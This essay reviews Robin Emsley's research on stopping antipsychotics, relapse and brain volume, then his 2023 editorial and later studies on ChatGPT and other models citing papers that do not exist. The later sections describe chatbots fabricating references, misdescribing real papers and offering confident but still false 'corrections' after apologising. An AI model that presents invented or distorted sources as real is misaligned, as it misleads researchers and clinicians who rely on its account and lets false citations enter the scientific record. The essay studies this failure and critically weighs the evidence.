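Emsley and his colleagues therefore did not go so far as to say that relapse damages the brain, but they still concluded that stopping antipsychotics should not be part of routine care. Emsley (2017) went further in a later commentary, *On discontinuing treatment in schizophrenia*. He urged doctors to advise every patient who had benefited against stopping, and to continue treatment indefinitely at the lowest effective dose. He also said he was uncomfortable with this because of the side effects, and called for urgent research into alternatives. Official advice remains divided. *Use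 and discontinuation of antipsychotic medication in 20 years* reports that British guidelines suggest about two years of treatment after remission from a first episode, while American ones recommend staying on the full dose.

### Withdrawal or the return of illness?

The British psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff, a long-standing critic of indefinite treatment, has argued that studies like Emsley's may count the effects of drug withdrawal as relapse. When a drug blocks dopamine receptors for a long time, the brain may become more sensitive to dopamine. If treatment then stops, normal amounts of dopamine could bring on psychosis, even in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Relapses cluster in the first three months after stopping, as this theory would predict. If the theory is right, discontinuation studies exaggerate the need for treatment, and reducing the dose much more slowly might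 be safer.

Emsley first replied by pointing to the symptoms of his 33 patients. Moncrieff had suggested that a withdrawal psychosis should have its own pattern of symptoms, but the relapses looked much like the first episodes, with somewhat milder psychotic symptoms. However, Emsley had not looked separately at the patients who relapsed soonest, in whom withdrawal is most plausible.

He did so in a larger group five years later. *Relapse After Antipsychotic Discontinuation in Schizophrenia as a Withdrawal Phenomenon* (Emsley, Nuamah and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed a trial in which 410 stable patients either continued monthly injections of paliperidone, a close relative of risperidone, or switched to placebo. Ninety-seven of 204 patients relapsed on placebo and 36 of 206 on paliperidone. The paliperidone group had not stopped their medication, so their relapses showed what the illness looks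 like when it returns without withdrawal.

Relapses on placebo and on paliperidone were nearly identical. Average PANSS scores were 75.6 on placebo and 75.2 on paliperidone, and the groups had similar levels of anxiety and agitation. Both groups worsened abruptly and recovered at about the same rate. The placebo group did not have the faster pulse, higher blood pressure, involuntary movements or raised prolactin that the researchers expected from withdrawal. On these measures, the 62 people who relapsed within three months of starting placebo differed from the 35 who relapsed later only in having lower systolic blood pressure.

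This is good evidence against a distinct withdrawal psychosis after a long-acting injection, but weaker evidence against withdrawal as a cause of relapse. Emsley thinks excess dopamine activity produces the symptoms of ordinary relapse, and a relapse caused by withdrawal might look the same if oversensitive receptors had the same effect. Injected drugs also leave the body slowly, which may protect against withdrawal, so the result may not apply to someone who suddenly stops taking tablets. The paper acknowledges this and calls for studies of tablets. A more direct test would be to randomly assign patients to stop quickly or very slowly and compare their relapse rates.

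### Does relapse do lasting harm?

Moncrieff has also challenged the assumption that relapse worsens the long-term outcome. *The association between relapse and the outcome of schizophrenia* (Moncrieff, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) used data from RADAR, an English trial that had assigned 253 people either to reduce their antipsychotic gradually or to stay on it. Over 24 months, 82 of them relapsed. At the end, those who had relapsed did not differ significantly from those who had not in social functioning, quality of life or symptoms, after adjusting for where each person had started. Even patients who had been admitted to hospital were, on average, no worse than at the start.

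The exception was employment status, which was more likely to have changed in people who relapsed, mostly because they had left a job, education or training. Losing a job can do lasting harm even without damage to the brain. The numbers were small, and the study may have been unable to detect an effect on overall employment.

The finding on social functioning is fairly solid, because the margin of error excluded a difference the researchers would have considered meaningful. The finding on symptoms is weaker, since under half the participants completed the PANSS at 24 months. More important for Emsley's argument, most participants had been in contact with mental health services for over ten years. If relapse does its damage early in the illness, this trial would not have detected it. Most of those who relapsed also continued or restarted medication, so the result does not show that untreated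 relapse is harmless.

In a commentary also titled *The association between relapse and the outcome of schizophrenia*, Trew, Rodda and Shergill (2025) pointed out that patients in the dose-reduction group had more relapses, and more severe ones, without the hoped-for gain in social functioning. They also questioned how well the trial's participants represent patients in general. Both points matter to someone deciding whether to reduce a dose, but neither contradicts the finding that people who relapsed were doing about as well two years on.

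For first-episode patients, the best evidence of lasting harm comes from the Hong Kong quetiapine trial. According to *Guidelines for Discontinuation of Antipsychotics in Patients Who Recover From First-Episode Schizophrenia*, 39 percent of those assigned to placebo had a poor outcome ten years later, compared with 21 percent of those who had stayed on quetiapine for the extra year. A poor outcome meant persistent psychotic symptoms, a need for clozapine (used when other treatments fail) or suicide. Moncrieff and colleagues object that the researchers chose this combined measure after the trial, and that the groups did not differ in symptoms, functioning or quality of life taken separately. These objections are fair, but unlike RADAR's comparison of people who did and did not relapse, this was a randomised comparison of first-episode patients.

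A newer Dutch trial, HAMLETT, assigned nearly 350 people in remission from a first episode either to reduce or stop their medication early or to stay on it for at least another year. Results published in 2025 showed that the early-reduction group had more relapses in the first year. By the third and fourth years, however, researchers rated that group's functioning as somewhat better, although the patients' own ratings showed no clear difference. Emsley was right that stopping early brings more relapses, but it is much less certain that those relapses leave most people worse off years later.

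### Brain scans and antipsychotics

Antipsychotics, like relapse, may cause changes in the brain. Studies have linked greater exposure to the drugs with loss of brain volume, and in 2017 Emsley listed this among the reasons for unease about indefinite treatment. His injection studies were a good way to examine the link because he knew exactly how much of the drug each patient had received.

In a 2017 study in *Psychological Medicine*, he and his colleagues used MRI to measure brain volume in 23 first-episode patients before treatment and after a year on the lowest effective dose of flupenthixol. They also scanned 53 healthy people twice. The volume of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fell by an average of 4.6 percent in patients and 1.1 percent in healthy people. Patients who had received more of the drug lost more volume. The loss was not related to how well patients responded to treatment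 or to their side effects, which the researchers took as a sign that it was not toxic, at least in the short term.

The size of the loss is doubtful. Healthy young adults normally lose much less than 1 percent of cortical volume a year, so some of the change in both groups was probably measurement error, and 23 patients are too few to average it out.

The cause is harder still to establish. Only the patients had the illness and took the drug, so either could explain how they differed from the healthy group. The link with dose seems to point to the drug, but doctors give higher doses to patients whose symptoms are harder to control, and a more severe illness might itself shrink the cortex. Smoking, cannabis, weight gain and stress could also contribute. Scanning more patients, as in the further MRI analysis Emsley was planning when he tried ChatGPT, would make the measurements more precise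 but wouldn't separate these possible causes.

Random assignment would remove this problem, but few researchers would now leave first-episode patients on placebo for a year. The closest evidence comes from an American trial of people who had recovered from a different illness, psychotic depression. They either stayed on the antipsychotic olanzapine or switched to placebo, and the cortex thinned more in those who stayed on the drug. Antipsychotics can therefore probably cause some of the change seen on scans. Finding out whether a slightly thinner cortex harms patients would take years of tests of memory, thinking and daily functioning alongside the scans.

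## The 2023 editorial on ChatGPT

Emsley tried ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, while planning his further MRI analysis. He described the experience in *ChatGPT* (Emsley, 2023), a short editorial published in *Schizophrenia* on 19 August 2023. As evidence, the editorial resembles a case report because it covers one user's work on one project, without a set protocol or a count of right and wrong answers. Emsley does not say which version of ChatGPT he used, but he attached the references and text it generated, so readers can check his main claims.

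### Five references on the thalamus

Emsley described his dataset to ChatGPT and asked for help with the study's methods. Most of the suggestions were sensible but predictable. His specific questions about the statistics got general answers and advice to consult a statistician. At this stage he was unimpressed but not concerned.

He then asked ChatGPT which brain regions would be of particular interest for antipsychotics. It suggested, among others, the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. This surprised him, so he asked for supporting literature. ChatGPT supplied five references, including papers attributed to established researchers in reputable journals. Emsley was excited because he had never come across these studies and they seemed to open up new analyses.

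He looked up the references on PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The first was a well-known study of brain changes over time, but it did not focus on the thalamus. He could not find three of the other four by author, title or journal, and Google Scholar did not help. When he searched by DOI, the code that identifies a paper online, he found unrelated papers.

Next he asked ChatGPT about studies he knew well, including his own, and some of the answers were plainly wrong. This may be his more important finding, because a nonexistent paper can be discovered with a search, while a false account of a real paper will be noticed only by someone who has read it. He also told ChatGPT to check one of the bad references. It produced an apology and a "correct" reference, which was also wrong, as was the next one.

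Finally, Emsley asked ChatGPT to write a 2,000-word editorial about its use in research. He had to ask several more times to get a complete list of references with matching citations in the text. The first reference was inappropriate and the fifth did not exist.

### How often ChatGPT invented references in 2023

Emsley cited three studies to show that his experience was not unusual. Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, had ChatGPT write 50 research proposals on medical topics. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had ChatGPT write 30 short papers. McGowan, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and Bard exhibit spontaneous citation fabrication during psychiatry literature search*, tested whether ChatGPT could add useful references to a literature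 search.

| | 50 proposals | 30 short papers | Psychiatry search |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 178 | 115 | 35 |
| Real, no error found | 61% | 7% | 6% |
| Real, with errors | 23% | 46% | 34% |
| No such publication | 16% | 47% | 60% |

Emsley reported the figures accurately, but the studies used different standards. Athaluri and colleagues checked only whether each reference existed and whether its DOI worked, so some of the 61 percent that passed may have had the wrong authors or year. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked seven details, including the PubMed number, which was wrong more than 90 percent of the time. They suggested that the references might have been more accurate if they had not asked for that number. In the psychiatry search, two references were correct and another 12 closely resembled real papers. Only the remaining 21, which McGowan and colleagues called a pastiche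 of several papers, correspond to the invented references in the other two studies.

Language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. References follow a rigid pattern, so a model can easily produce a plausible combination of authors, title and journal. If a paper appears often in the training text, the most likely continuation may well be the real reference, but for a rarely cited paper it is more likely to be a blend of different references. Identification numbers are especially hard to get right because they can't be inferred from the rest of the reference.

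The results of a later experiment, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, fit this account. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, invented 6 percent of its references on major depression but 28 percent on binge eating disorder and 29 percent on body dysmorphic disorder, which are less familiar subjects. Of 33 invented references with a DOI, 21 had the DOI of a real but unrelated paper, as in Emsley's test. His question about antipsychotics and the thalamus was narrow, so he may have seen a higher error rate than someone asking about schizophrenia in general.

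The version of ChatGPT also mattered. Less than three weeks after the editorial, Walters and Wilder (2023) published *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, which compared GPT-3.5, which was free, with GPT-4, which cost $20 a month. Each model wrote literature reviews on the same 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent. If Emsley used the free version, as a new user probably would, he did not test the best model then on sale. But even 18 percent is far too high for anyone who does not intend to check the references.

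### Hallucination, fabrication or confabulation?

Emsley thought it both charitable and wrong to call these errors hallucinations. Hallucinations are false perceptions, and a program that generates text perceives nothing, although he does not spell out this second point. He preferred "fabrication" and "falsification", two terms from the rules on research misconduct. The US Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. The terms match his two findings quite well, since ChatGPT had made up some papers and misreported others. For anyone who assumes there was no malicious intent, he accepted "confabulations", a term he took from McGowan and colleagues. A person who confabulates fills a gap in memory with an invented account without meaning to deceive.

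The misconduct terms fit ChatGPT poorly because the rules behind them are about people. In the US, a finding of misconduct requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error does not count. As an accusation, "fabrication" therefore implies a culprit. Emsley's concession about intent partly answers this objection, but his other language undermines the concession. He saw "a decided reluctance" in ChatGPT's failure to finish the reference list, and he compared the chatbot to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica, or pathological lying. These descriptions attribute more of a mind to ChatGPT than "hallucination" does. The misconduct rules apply more naturally to researchers, since one who submits a chatbot's references unchecked, knowing that many are false, may well be acting recklessly.

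Calling a reference "fabricated" need not imply that someone is to blame. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had used the word this way in May 2023, before Emsley's editorial, and it is now common in studies of reference accuracy. In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's input, its cited sources or verifiable information, and "fabrication" for the creation of sources, data or documents that do not exist. They add that such output does not imply human-like intent to deceive.

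Others had objected to "hallucination" before Emsley did. In April 2023 an essay in Undark argued that language models have no sense impressions, nor beliefs in the usual sense, and that "confabulation" would be a better psychiatric term. In May the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a computing centre at Aarhus University in Denmark, objected in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that the term was imprecise and potentially stigmatising, according to Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They proposed naming the particular error instead, for example "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization", because they thought specific labels would help people understand what causes each kind. They also asked GPT-3.5 for advice on alternatives.

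Emsley does not cite them or mention stigma, which is surprising given that he has spent his career treating people with schizophrenia. Their argument depends on whether calling a chatbot's mistakes hallucinations makes people think worse of patients, which only an experiment could show. PsySSA made a gentler version of the point in 2026, writing that AI "produces errors" while people with schizophrenia experience something that feels completely real.

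The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, proposed the word "bullshit" in 2024, as Dolan (2024) reported in *Scholars*. They use it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Their argument counts against both "hallucination", which Emsley rejected, and "confabulation", his fallback. Both words suggest that something goes wrong when a model makes a false statement, but the model produces true statements by the same process of prediction. This is a fair point about how the text arises, but it is less help to a researcher who needs a word for the bad references in a list.

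"Confabulation" has had the most support from people who work on the mind. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) took up the case for changing the metaphor in November 2023. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, prefer "confabulation" for language models but accept "hallucination" for speech recognition, where software takes in sound and sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. They stress that language models resemble people who confabulate only in behaviour, since the models have no memories of events and no awareness. They do not count a mistake repeated from the training data as confabulation, because the error was already in the data.

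Computer scientists have given "confabulation" a narrower, testable meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulations as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the same question may get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. The string of failed "corrections" Emsley received resembles this, although he asked for a correction each time rather than just repeating the question. The definition also suggests checking references by running the same prompt several times to see which ones recur. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) found that 89 percent of the references a model gave at least twice in such runs were real.

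Emsley was right that "hallucination" fits poorly under psychiatry's definition, but the word already had a separate meaning in computing, and few readers can have thought ChatGPT was perceiving things that weren't there. "Fabricated" is the better adjective for a reference that does not exist, because it describes the result without assuming a cause. For the process, "confabulation" seems better than "fabrication", provided readers don't take the comparison with human memory too literally.

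Emsley's warning seems to have spread more widely than the terms he proposed. Palmisani, Segelcke and Vollert (2024), in *Navigating the light and shadow of scientific publishing*, cite the editorial for the danger that chatbots will spread false information and add to the output of "paper mills", businesses that sell fake research papers. Emsley does not mention paper mills. They also cite the editorial when advising people to supervise AI translation. But they still call the problem hallucination, and favour responsible use of AI over avoiding it. De Boer and colleagues arrive at his second choice of word without citing him.

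Emsley recorded a video about the editorial. It is unclear whether he has written on AI since. *Schizophrenia* has published other work on the subject, including a 2025 review of AI in diagnosis and treatment that PsySSA recommends.

### His advice and the newer models

Emsley told readers to use ChatGPT "at your own peril" and did not recommend it as an aid to scientific writing. He also asked how anyone could permit such a defective tool in research without a public outcry and calls to prohibit it.

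Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates from 10.2 to 98.4 percent without web search. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3 percent of responses contained an invented reference and only 31.8 percent were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. Declining is an improvement on what Emsley encountered, since a researcher loses little when a model gives no reference. Naser found that newer models were not necessarily better. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 invented 57 percent of its references, compared with 49 percent for its predecessor, while GPT-5-mini invented 11 percent.

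Tests of ChatGPT itself give mixed results. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5 Using the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that the default version invented 195 of 2,736 references, or 7 percent, and got fewer than half completely right. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* reports that 15 of the 45 references in a single output from a later version could not be found on PubMed. The prompts and topics differed, so these results do not show that ChatGPT got worse.

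Web search can greatly reduce the rate of invented references. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), three AI tools from mid-2025 invented 22 of 641 references, about 3 percent. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches the web in many steps before writing a report, invented none, and 78 percent of its references were perfect. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in lists of up to ten on heart disease. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh entry.

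But *GhostCite* (2026) found no consistent benefit from search across 13 models, perhaps because a model can search the web and still write a reference from memory. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten search-equipped models and agents cited. Between 3 and 13 percent were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a simple link checker, the share of dead links fell from between 5 and 16 percent to below 1 percent.

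Emsley's advice was reasonable for the ChatGPT that most people could use in 2023, but as a rule against any use of such tools for scientific writing, it now looks too broad. A researcher can use one to find papers, then open and read each paper, as Emsley did. His account also includes some sensible suggestions on methods, and invented references are no reason to avoid a chatbot for translation or grammar. He is still right that nobody should cite a paper on a chatbot's recommendation.

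### False references in print and the risk from AI

Emsley wrote in the editorial that fear of human extinction seemed to be driving much of the global move to regulate AI, but that masses of fictitious material entering the scientific literature seemed to him "a more immediate threat". Three months earlier, in May 2023, several hundred researchers and company leaders had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

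Fictitious references have since entered the literature in growing numbers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. HealthDay reports that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references checked were invented, or about one in 24,000.

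Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reported a much higher figure. They searched large databases for the titles of 111 million references and measured how much the share without a match had risen from its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the increase in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, equaled 0.27 percent of references, or about one in 370. Across PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), they estimated nearly 147,000 invented references for 2025.

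The two audits used the same archive but counted differently. Topaz and colleagues left out the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed number. Invented papers are less likely to have one, so they probably missed most cases. Zhao and colleagues made their estimate without classifying individual references, by assuming that ordinary mistakes and citations of works outside the databases stayed about as common as before. Both audits found a steep rise, and the true figure is probably between the two.

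Neither audit proves that AI caused the rise. Practical Neurology reports that Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause and listed paper mills and deliberate misconduct as other possibilities. But the timing suggests AI, and Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing. The problem affects even experts on language models. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in nearly 300 papers from leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025.

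Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints to publication and found that 85 percent of the invented references were still there. Retraction Watch describes an editorial published by the editors of a higher education journal in which at least nine of 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. Emsley had ChatGPT write a similar editorial as a test, but he did not publish it.

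Emsley recognised the problem partly because he knew his field. Zhao and colleagues found that, in the biomedical papers they examined, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had on average 27 percent fewer earlier publications than senior authors on comparable papers. The gap was wider among preprints. People who know the literature less well are more likely to need help finding papers and less likely to notice a false reference.

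Emsley was therefore right that fictitious material would reach the literature soon, although "masses" describes the total amount better than its share of the literature. He compares the timing of this harm with that of extinction, but he does not argue that extinction is unlikely or that regulators should ignore it. Counts of false references cannot settle either question, and the harm that comes first may still be the smaller one.

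These audits searched only for papers that do not exist, but Emsley found that ChatGPT had also misreported real papers, including his own. A false claim with a real reference would pass these checks. In medicine, it could do more harm than a claim with an invented one, because a doctor who looked up the reference would find a genuine paper and might read only the title.
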